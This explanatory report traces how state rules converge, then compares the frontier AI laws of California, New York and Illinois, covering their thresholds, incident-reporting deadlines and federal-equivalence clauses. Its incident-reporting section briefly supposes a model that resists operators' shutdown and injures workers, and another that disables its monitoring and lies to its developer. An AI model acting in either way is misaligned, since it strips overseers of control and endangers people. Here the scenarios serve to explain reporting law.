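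After the ruling, a trailer with straight flaps could travel through both Illinois and Arkansas. The uniformity came from the 45 or more states that already allowed straight flaps, and the Court only removed the exception. It did not write a mudguard standard, and the federal agency that regulated trucking had expressly declined to write one. If half the states had required curved guards and half straight ones, there would have been no exception to remove. A court can uphold or strike down a law, but it can't draft a specification, revise it later or inspect trailers.

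In *Bibb*, the Court wrote that a new safety device could be "so compelling" that the first state to require it would not have to give way, but it found Illinois's evidence too weak to meet that test.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws that treat local and outside companies alike. It urged "extreme caution" before judges strike down such laws, but did not rule out challenges.

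In *Ross*, five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought courts could weigh such burdens against a law's local benefits. Only four held both views, so California won. The majority tied this balancing test so closely to discrimination that the Congressional Research Service expects future challengers to need a claim that the law discriminates against out-of-state interests. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four, refused to limit the test to discriminatory laws or to laws affecting trucks, trains and other means of transport.

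*Bibb* probably still applies when a company cannot comply with two states' rules at once. The truckers had a trial record detailing hours, welds and cargoes, whereas the pork producers lost on their written complaint, before any trial. No state required the confinement that California banned, so a farmer could comply everywhere by following California's rule. A heater maker would have a better case than the farmers if one state required a manual reset and another required an automatic restart, but it would be relying on a 1959 decision about trucks. A company that objects only to the expense would probably lose.

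### One hose coupling, on paper

States and cities can also agree on a standard and then not use it. Firefighters can draw water from a hydrant only if its thread fits their hose. Early hydrant makers patented their own threads to keep competitors out, so neighbouring towns had equipment that did not connect.

After a great fire in Boston in 1872, fire chiefs from around the country met in Baltimore in 1873 and called for a single standard hose coupling. The Bureau of Standards' *National Standard Hose Couplings and Fittings for Public Fire Service* (1914) reports that the chiefs' association chose eight threads to the inch in 1875 and confirmed that choice in 1876, then changed to six in 1879 and seven and a half in 1891. In 1878 members reported that cities had not followed the recommendation, supposedly because it was impractical, and asked for a bill in Congress with penalties. By 1890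 one speaker was pleading that the exact size mattered far less than having a single thread.

In February 1904 a fire destroyed 1,526 buildings in Baltimore. Engine companies from Washington arrived by train within hours, but their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Seck and Evans (2004) report in *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* that an employee of the Bureau of Standards found about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling across the country. The National Fire Protection Association had wanted a standard before the fire but received little support. In 1905 it published one, with seven and a half threads to the inch for the ordinary 2.5-inch hose.

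The Bureau thought six threads per inch would be stronger, but most cities already used seven, seven and a half or eight. With an adjustable cutting tool, a workman could cheaply make more than 70% of the couplings then in use fit the new standard without taking them off the hose. The drafters of the boiler code also kept close to what makers were already doing.

St. Louis, which used six threads, converted anyway. City employees changed over 11,000 hydrant outlets at an average of $2.82 each, about $31,000 in all, and the hose couplings at $1 each. East St. Louis, across the river, followed because it would need the larger city's help in a big fire. Springfield, Massachusetts, changed 1,350 hydrants in the winter of 1910–11, and three neighbouring towns then did the same. The Bureau guessed that New York might not want to change because it had an enormous stock of eight-thread equipment.

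Engineers, waterworks, insurers and fire chiefs all endorsed the standard, and nobody proposed a rival. But by 1914 only 287 of about 8,000 cities and towns conformed to it. Although 897 cities had agreed to adopt it by 1917, only 390 were using it. The number of cities using it reached 700 in 1924.

A century after the Baltimore fire, Seck and Evans tried to find out which hydrants the 48 largest cities used. There was no central record, so they started with a hydrant maker's files and asked each city's fire chief to check the entry for that city.

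| Hydrant connections in 2004 | Cities, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Both hose and pump connections to the national standard | 18 |
| Standard hose connection only | 22 |
| Standard pump connection only | 3 |
| Neither | 5 |

New York's hose connections still had eight threads to the inch. Baltimore had converted gradually after its fire. Oakland converted only after October 1991, when a fire there killed 25 people and destroyed almost 2,450 houses. Crews from other departments had arrived with standard 2.5-inch couplings, but Oakland's hydrants had 3-inch ones. The Bureau's 1914 list of places that used the standard or could adapt to it had included Oakland, so either the city did not belong on the list or it later stopped qualifying.

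Whether places settle on one standard depends mostly on how often their differences cost someone money. Adaptors let fire crews connect to a neighbour's hydrants, and departments around Washington still carry them because the city's pump connections differ from those in Maryland. With adaptors, keeping different connections costs very little each year, and the serious losses come in the rare fire when a crew lacks the right one. The shipping line that asked the government to act in 1904 had to carry five different hose connections on its vessels to call at seven ports. It paid for the differences on every voyage, whereas most cities paid nothing until they had a fire too big for their own engines.

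### Three building codes become one

Building codes came closer to a single national rule. For much of the twentieth century, three regional organisations of building officials each published a model code, one used mainly in the Northeast and Midwest, one in the West and one in the South. A company selling a new kind of wall panel nationwide had to satisfy all three. In 1994 the organisations set up a joint body, the International Code Council, which published a single set of codes in 2000. The three organisations merged into it in 2003. All fifty states now use its building code at state or local level.

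States still amend the building code and adopt new editions at different times, as they do with the electrical code. California adds requirements for earthquakes and Florida for hurricanes. These differences do less harm than two kinds of mudguard would, because an engineer already has to design each large building for the ground, wind and snow at its site, and a local amendment is one more input. F is small when every unit is already a separate version. Mobile homes are different because they are built in factories, and in 1974 Congress ordered a federal department to write one national construction standard for them.

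### When industry asks for federal law

If a court won't help and other states won't copy the rule, a company can ask Congress for a single national one. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in 1985 that industries do this when state laws are inconsistent and getting stricter. Their examples were car makers and the soft-coal industry, which sought uniform national standards in the first major federal air pollution laws. DeShazo and Jody Freeman call this defensive preemption in their 2007 article *Timing and form of federal regulation*. The industry wants a ceiling, a federal rule that states may not exceed. Environmental groups and some states want a floor, either because they fear that states will weaken their rules to attract factories or because pollution drifts in from neighboring states.

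DeShazo and Freeman thought state climate laws would lead both industry and environmentalists to lobby Congress. Industry would want relief from the patchwork of state rules, and environmentalists would want more than states could achieve alone. DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to pass a climate law that included emissions trading fairly soon. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

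*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston 2014) attributes that failure to most states' heavy reliance on coal or gas for electricity. These states would have lost money under the law, at least for some decades, so their representatives had no reason to support it. Johnston also gives a different account of the 1970 Clean Air Act, in which older industrial states were already cleaning up their air and wanted federal minimums that would bind the less developed states competing with them for factories. In this account, the pressure for federal law came from places with strict rules, including their industries and unions, rather than from companies trying to escape those rules.

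The two accounts may fit different cases. Carmakers sell across state lines and want one design, while the owner of a factory in one state cares about what rivals elsewhere have to pay. Either way, companies want a federal law much more often than they get one. Philip Morris said it preferred a national cigarette standard to New York's, but Congress never passed one. The pork industry was still asking Congress for relief in July 2025, two years after it lost in court.

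An industry may also ask for less than a national standard. Members of Congress who opposed California's pork rule introduced the Ending Agricultural Trade Suppression Act, which would have barred states from imposing stricter requirements on out-of-state farmers than federal law or the farmers' own states did. No federal law governed how farmers confine pigs, so the bill would have left each farmer under home-state rules, which could still differ between states.

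Uniform state laws can make Congress more or less likely to pass a national rule, and it is hard to predict which. *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1999) notes that Congress may take such laws as a sign that it need not act, or as evidence that a national rule has support. The first happened with cigarettes and the second with car equipment.

### The case for letting states differ

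Differences between state rules can also be worth having, as an example from Johnston shows. Three states each have a polluted lake that costs $100 to clean. Cleaning is worth $20 to the people of the first state, $110 to the second and $150 to the third. If each state decides for itself, the second and third clean their lakes, and the country gains $10 plus $50, or $60. If the three must vote on one rule, the second and third outvote the first, all three lakes get cleaned, and the country spends $300 for $280 of benefit. This result depends on each lake affecting only the people near it. It would change if dirty water flowed into the next state, or if a company had to build a separate product for each lake.

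The second argument is that states learn from one another. After New York passed its cigarette law, other states could see that sales and prices held steady. If Congress had imposed one rule first, nobody could have compared New York's cigarettes with those sold in Massachusetts and California.

Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein, two law and economics scholars, have pressed this point the hardest. Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, studied the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body made up mostly of lawyers appointed by governors, which drafts laws for every state to pass. They found that states tend to adopt the proposals where the benefits of uniformity outweigh the drawbacks and to pass over the others. But the commissioners also propose many laws that fail this test, and their influence gets some of those adopted.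 Kobayashi and Ribstein (1995), in *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, studied state laws on limited liability companies, a form of business that states wrote into law one by one. The laws became similar where similarity was useful, without a central drafter, and herd behaviour did not explain it.

Their 1999 article applies this to a fast-moving technology. The commissioners had just approved a uniform law on software licences, which Kobayashi and Ribstein thought premature because drafters had to guess how well rules would work for products that were still changing. A uniform law also changes in jumps, because the commissioners have to reopen the text and every legislature then has to pass the revision, during which time the states drift apart again. They also worried that well-funded lobbies would be heard more than poor ones, which could not attend every drafting meeting because the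 meetings took place all over the country. They doubted that many states would adopt the law, and in the end only Virginia and Maryland did.

In *State Regulation of Electronic Commerce*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (2001) disputed the common belief that individual states can't sensibly regulate business on the internet. For software contracts, they proposed letting the parties choose which state's law applied, instead of making the law uniform. That could work for a licence, where both sides agree to the terms. It works much less well for safety, because a heater can burn down the house of a neighbour who never agreed to anything with its maker.

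How much states learn from having different rules depends on what they disagree about. Nobody learned much from the differing hose threads, because almost any thread would have worked if everybody had used it. With pork, the states disagree about how much a pig's suffering should count, and California's experience will not settle that for Iowa. Experiments help most when states want the same result but don't know whether a rule will achieve it or what it will cost, as with cigarettes.

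### Five conditions

Five conditions seem to affect whether states end up with one rule. The evidence comes from a handful of industries, most of which attract attention because their rules converged, so these conditions are a rough guide and not a tested theory.

1. The states need a finished test or specification that they can copy. It doesn't have to be the best one available. The hose thread was weaker than it might have been, and the filter paper in the cigarette test is a poor stand-in for a sofa.

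2. The makers should bear the cost of the differences. Boiler and cigarette makers did, so they had a reason to accept a common rule or even campaign for one. Hydrant makers profited from incompatible threads, and the cities that suffered did so only once in several decades. A good standard without this condition will probably do about as well as the hose coupling did.

3. Somebody has to maintain the text between disasters. The boiler code had a permanent committee that answered questions and issued revisions, while the fire chiefs adopted three different threads in sixteen years. This condition looks weaker than the first two, since the states have kept the cigarette rule uniform largely by ignoring newer editions of the test.

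4. Each state needs to accept checks carried out elsewhere. The National Board's shared examination made this possible for boilers. The condition matters less when anybody can see whether the product complies. A hose coupling either fits the hydrant or it doesn't.

5. The division of power between Congress and the states should be reasonably settled. Congress left boilers on land to the states. For cars it wrote a preemption clause, and judges still disagreed about what that clause meant for one headlamp. While the question is open, a company may do better to spend its money on a lawsuit or a federal bill than on complying, and a legislature has less reason to copy a rule that Congress might soon displace.

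## What state frontier AI laws share and where they differ

Three states enacted nearly the same law for frontier developers within ten months. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. The cigarette fire rule took about three years to spread from its first state to its third.

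### What the three statutes require

The enacted texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York bill replaced the version of RAISE that the state's legislators had first passed. Long stretches of the three texts are identical.

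| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | A single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion | Same | Same |
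| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one, on ten topics | Same ten topics, described "in detail" | Same ten topics, from 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | With or before each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel at large developers | None | Yes, with the same channel |
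| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Enforcing office | Office of Emergency Services takes reports; the attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services takes reports; the attorney general sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security takes reports; the attorney general sues |
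| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and a yearly audit from 2028 |

The definition of catastrophic risk depends on the cause of the harm as well as the number of casualties. The harm must come from a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. All three states exclude information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, so a model that repeats a published chemistry textbook creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, even if a reader uses it to cause harm.

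None of the three laws contains a test method or a performance threshold. Each large developer chooses its own tests, limits and precautions but must publish and follow them, and the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. Leaving these choices to developers probably made agreement easier, since no legislature had to decide how much danger is acceptable.

Companies above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must report incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and publish a few basic facts with each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The main penalty sections in all three states apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face those fines.

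The remaining differences are mostly administrative. New York and Illinois require a large developer to file an ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement is valid for two years in New York and one in Illinois, and both states set a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without one. California does not require this filing.

The laws differ in how they protect whistleblowers, and summaries have confused the differences. California's SB 53 required an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors, before Illinois did. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly presents these requirements as an Illinois improvement on California's approach. If anything, California's section is stronger, since a court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins,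 and an employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Illinois did add its emergency agency to the list of officials to whom an employee may safely report. New York's RAISE gives employees none of these protections.

### How New York's law came to resemble California's

The shared text began with a failed California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), SB 1047 would have put duties on computing-power suppliers and auditors as well as developers. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely. Newsom objected that a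 law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the next round of bills, in California, New York and Michigan, focused on transparency and did less about liability.

New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, so at first the two states were writing different laws. Hochul signed RAISE on 19 December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with legislators on what would change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators introduced the amendments in January, and the new text replaced the whole article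 she had signed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes much of the replacement as California's text, with several provisions kept from the original RAISE.

| | Earlier version of RAISE | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations |
| Smaller models | Also covered if a developer distilled them from a larger one at a cost of at least $5 million | Not covered |
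| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that pass a threshold based on computing | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Distillation means training a small model on a large model's output. CSIS thinks the legislators included it because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a cheap and capable distilled model in January 2025. CSIS thinks they removed it because the wording would miss small, powerful models that other techniques could produce. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is the source for the lower penalties.

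The first version of RAISE also required whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, but the final text included neither. Hochul openly pressed for the amendments, and CSIS attributes the loss of outside evaluation to fierce opposition from industry. California's legislators had similarly added an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

CSIS's broader explanation for the laws' similarity is that the same people and companies worked on all of them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair of another working group on that code and helped write the AI policy report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Legislators in different states coordinated their bills. Many of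 the same campaign groups, some funded by the same philanthropies, took part on both continents, and regulators heard from the same few companies, chiefly Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The 10^26 threshold came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden.

This explains well why the European and American rules cover the same subjects, such as safety frameworks and incident reports. It is less useful for judging influence, because a list of participants can't show who changed what. The American states' rules are also similar for a simpler reason, which is copying. Both SB 53 and the new RAISE open by finding that their own state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", in a sentence that is identical apart from the state's name. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a bill from February, proposed a public computing centre called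 ILCompute, and SB 53 had earlier provided for a consortium to plan one called CalCompute.

The Illinois act drops ILCompute and combines its two predecessors, taking its whistleblower rules from California and its 72-hour reporting deadline, rising penalties and ownership statement from New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced a day after the ILCompute bill, would instead have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer would also have counted as complying if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

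### One incident on four clocks

Each state requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" and defines the term the same way. The definition covers any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about. It also covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the internal numbers set in training), if either leads to death or injury. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The states set different reporting deadlines and start counting from different points.

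Suppose a frontier model controls the ventilation in a chemical warehouse. On Monday 1 March 2027, the operators try to switch it off, but it keeps overriding them, and two workers go to hospital after breathing fumes. The warehouse complains to the developer. At noon on Wednesday 3 March, the developer's engineers read the logs and have good reason to believe that the model escaped control and caused the injuries. They confirm this at noon on Friday 12 March.

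| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | "Discovering" the incident; 15 days | 18 March, or 27 March if discovery means confirmation |
| New York | A determination that it happened, or facts that support a reasonable belief; 72 hours | Noon on 6 March |
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief; 72 hours | Noon on 6 March |
| EU code of practice | Harm to a person's health; 15 days | 18 March, counting from the engineers' first findings |

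California's statute does not define discovery, so a company could argue for the later date. New York's wording has a similar gap because it requires a report within 72 hours of a determination "or" within 72 hours of the facts. A company that waited for its engineers to finish might claim that reporting on 15 March met the first trigger. That reading would make the second trigger pointless, and a careful lawyer would not rely on it. Illinois's legislators removed the problem by keeping only the second trigger. Summaries of New York's law usually mention the 72 hours but not when they start, which could change the deadline by nine days.

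CSIS groups Illinois with California as a state with a 15-day reporting deadline, but the Illinois act as enacted sets a 72-hour deadline. Reports go to both the attorney general and the emergency agency.

All three states shorten the deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the engineers found on Wednesday that the model was still running the ventilation in two other warehouses and that people there might die, they would have until noon on Thursday 4 March to tell an appropriate authority such as the police.

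The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that has signed it must meet a different set of reporting deadlines. CSIS lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline would move from 18 March to 13 March if one of the warehouse workers died, to 8 March if the model also committed a serious breach of another company's computers, and to 5 March if it cut off a city's electricity.

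Some incidents would have to be reported only in Europe or only in the three states. If a model blacked out a city for a day without hurting anyone, its developer would have to report the incident in Europe within two days. None of the three states would require a report unless the damage passed $1 billion or the model had been deceiving its developer. Conversely, a developer might catch a model in its own laboratory disabling its monitoring and lying about it, with nobody harmed. All three states would require a report if this materially raised catastrophic risk, but none of the four European tiers would cover it.

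These differences are mild for the developer. As with the two heater limits of 80 °C and 90 °C, meeting the strictest rule satisfies the others. No state forbids an early report, and all three reporting forms require the same contents: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company that sends one document to every office by noon on Saturday meets all three deadlines, and it can amend the report later.

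A developer still has to send its report to each state's office separately, since no state accepts a report made to another. New York's office may also write regulations, and the statute invites it to consider further reporting and publication requirements. The reporting forms match now, but New York could change its own without the other states' agreement.

### When a federal rule can replace a state's

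All three legislatures expected that the federal government might regulate the same thing later, and each included an equivalence clause. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) sets out the common procedure. In California and New York it works like this:

1. The state recognises a federal document. The office that receives incident reports may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. The federal document doesn't have to require any report to the state.
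2. The developer elects to use it, by declaring to the state office that it will follow the federal document.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with its own reporting rule, to the extent that the developer meets the federal one. In New York it must also send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.
4. If the developer breaches the federal document, it has breached state law.

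Step 4 can make a company worse off than if it had done nothing. Suppose a federal agency issues guidance that incidents should be reported within 48 hours, California recognises it, and a large developer declares that it will follow it. If the developer then reports an incident after 60 hours, it has violated California law and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, even though the report would have been almost two weeks early under California's own rule. The federal guidance might have been voluntary until the developer made its declaration. A developer can withdraw its declaration, but presumably that wouldn't undo an earlier violation.

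The procedure also avoids much of the trouble that defeated the Kansas wiring law, because a state official reviews an existing federal document before it has any effect under state law. If the federal rule later becomes too weak, the offices in California and New York must revoke their recognition.

Illinois's clause reaches further in two ways. A developer that chooses to comply through a recognised federal document counts as complying with the whole act, including its framework and annual audit requirements, not just the reporting rule. The Illinois agency also "shall" designate documents that qualify, while the other two offices "may" do so.

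In return, Illinois sets a harder test for the federal document. It must match Illinois on incident reporting, aim to assess or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's own. On the plainest reading, one document has to do all of this. A federal rule about incident reports alone could therefore satisfy the incident-reporting requirements in California and New York, but not the one in Illinois. A broad federal law with audits could replace the entire Illinois act, but a developer would still owe California and New York their frameworks and transparency reports.

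The clauses let a state office recognise a federal document, but not another state's law or the EU's code. Recognising those as well would have been the quickest way to turn four reports into one. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses may also protect the state laws in court, because a state that already accepts an equivalent federal rule is less obviously in conflict with it.

### Michigan and Massachusetts

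Michigan's House Bill 4668 departs furthest from the shared text. According to CSIS, it would cover developers that had spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all their models in the previous 12 months. Developers could decide whether and how to report incidents, but would have to hire outside auditors. As of June 2026 the bill was not close to final approval, and CSIS thought the audit requirement might be dropped, as California's was.

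Massachusetts has two frontier AI proposals. Senate Bill 2630 follows California closely, with the same revenue and 50-casualty thresholds and optional outside evaluation. The proposal that matters now is a section the state Senate added to a large economic development bill on 24 July 2026. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The House had passed its own version of the economic bill by 148 votes to 2, without any frontier AI provisions.

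Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that six legislators began negotiating a joint text on 30 July and had not agreed on one by 3 December. The bill will lapse at the end of the session unless both chambers pass the same text by 5 January 2027. The chair of the House budget committee has warned that lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills in negotiation.

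The Information describes Anthropic as at odds with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that it would cause confusion. Rules about publishing documents were much less contested by the time Illinois passed its version. The Massachusetts Senate's section covers testing, and it would be the first real departure from the pattern of states copying one another's frontier laws.

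### One model and many documents

A heater maker sells one version everywhere if meeting the strictest rules costs less than making a separate version. The same cost comparison gives very different results for an AI model and for its paperwork.

A second version of a frontier model could require a second training run. The earlier version of RAISE set its main threshold at $100 million in computing costs, which gives some idea of the price. If one state required developers to leave certain biological data out of training, hardly any developer would train a separate model for that state. Most would instead change the model for the whole country or stop offering it in that state. A single large state could therefore set the rule for all fifty, more easily than New York did with cigarettes.

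So far, though, no state has used that power, because the three laws are mainly about documents. Suppose a company spends $50,000 a year on lawyers and staff time for each state's filings. If all fifty states had their own forms, the bill would be $2.5 million, or half a per cent of revenue for a company that had only just passed the $500 million threshold. It would be an irritation and not much more. Boiler makers lost real money to differing state rules, and frontier developers have less reason to campaign for one form. (They have plenty of reason to care about audits and tests, where the differences would be expensive.)

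Unlike a heater, a framework published online costs the same whether one state requires it or fifty, and people in every state can read it. A developer will therefore probably write one framework that satisfies the most demanding wording, currently New York's "in detail". From 2028, the audit reports Illinois requires will also be public, with redactions, so people in Texas will be able to read them even though Texas does not require them.

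### Chatbots, hiring and high-risk systems

State rules on other uses of AI, such as companion chatbots that imitate a friend or partner, have converged less. New York requires operators to remind every user at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, sets the same interval but only for users the operator knows to be minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break. That year, Illinois instead barred companies from offering therapy by AI.

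New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use an automated tool to screen job candidates. Illinois amended its civil rights law to require employers to tell workers when they use AI in hiring decisions and to prohibit uses that discriminate. Colorado passed the broadest law in 2024. It covers "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. That same year, Texas prohibited only AI built or used with the intent to discriminate.

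Several things keep these rules from converging. They address different harms, so states never had a single text to copy. Colorado and Texas disagree about what discrimination is, and experience in one state will not settle that for the other, much as California's pork rule will not persuade Iowa. The rules also cover far more companies, and those companies can maintain separate versions at little expense. A chatbot operator can show a reminder to users in one state and not in the next, and an employer usually knows where a job is. The formula predicts that such companies will comply state by state and that nobody will push very hard for uniformity.

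California and Illinois barred their cities from regulating frontier models, but New York's RAISE Act has no such clause. Chicago, for example, cannot pass its own version of SB 315.

### A national standard or a patchwork

Lawyers disagree about whether the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. Capitol News Illinois used the same phrase in reporting the signing of SB 315. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see the Illinois act as an addition to an "emerging patchwork". The law firm Wiley makes a similar complaint about New York in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, citing the 72-hour deadline.

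The first view is right about what developers must publish, but weaker on confidential reporting and enforcement. Ohio residents can read a developer's framework, but Ohio's officials will not receive its incident reports, and Ohio's attorney general can't sue if the developer ignores its own framework. Calling this a national standard also assumes that the three texts will stay alike, and no committee keeps them aligned, as one did for boilers. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's office starts annual recommendations in 2028 and Illinois's agency in 2029. California's department must take account of federal and international thresholds, but the three offices don't have to consult one another, and each legislature would have to pass its own amendment. The computing threshold of 10^26 operations is the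 number most likely to change. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above it in May 2026, though the true count was probably higher because developers seldom publish how much computing they use.

Some people like the laws because they require so little. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

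Smaller companies and their investors object to the cost of many state laws and to where such laws may lead. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has argued that state rules on how companies develop models favour the largest developers, which already have compliance departments. This seems overstated for the three enacted laws. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the thresholds mostly achieve this. Start-ups that train modest models have no obligations under these laws.

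The objection is stronger in borderline cases. Many start-ups download a large open model and fine-tune it. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself "has used, or intends to use". Illinois left those words out, and the count of computing power includes the original training run, so a start-up could reasonably wonder whether fine-tuning somebody else's model makes it a frontier developer there. It would face none of the main fines, but it might need a lawyer to confirm that. Michigan's $5 million threshold would cover cheaper models. Its second condition of $100 million would still exempt most start-ups, but a fast-growing one could cross that line well before it had $500 million in revenue.

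## Whether there is an AI test that states could all adopt

States could copy a written specification for boilers, sealed-beam headlamps and cigarette tests, but the frontier AI laws contain no such specification. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, added by SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that "describes how" it approaches ten topics, including "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Illinois uses the same words, and New York requires the description to be "in detail". With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its assessments and their results. A developer that asked its model twenty chemistry questions and one that ran a month of trials with working biologists could both comply, as long as each followed its own framework and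 described it honestly.

Before legislators voted, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection advised members in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". In the version of RAISE published by the New York State Senate, legislators declared that "standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary but did not standardise any measurement. The three states therefore agree on what developers must disclose but have left open how to measure it.

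The laws do leave room for a standard test. The first of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body adopted a good test, large developers would have to explain how they approached it, without any new legislation. They could presumably explain that they had decided not to use it.

### One measurement already in law

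New York City does require a specific measurement. Since July 2023, the yearly bias audits of hiring tools under its Local Law 144 have had to include an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. If the tool moves forward 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women. If the tool scores applicants instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

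Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that ratio, although the employer may still face a claim under discrimination law.

The formula is simple, but auditors still applied it differently. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 116 audits found up to November 2024. Under the city's definition no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when looking for the highest rate. The city lets them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants, 40 of 100 Black applicants and 3 of 4 Native Hawaiian applicants.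 If an auditor includes Native Hawaiian applicants, the highest rate is 0.75 and the ratio for Black applicants is 0.53. If the auditor leaves them out, the highest rate is 0.5 and the ratio for Black applicants is 0.8. If the auditor leaves them out of the comparison but still reports their ratio, it is 1.5.

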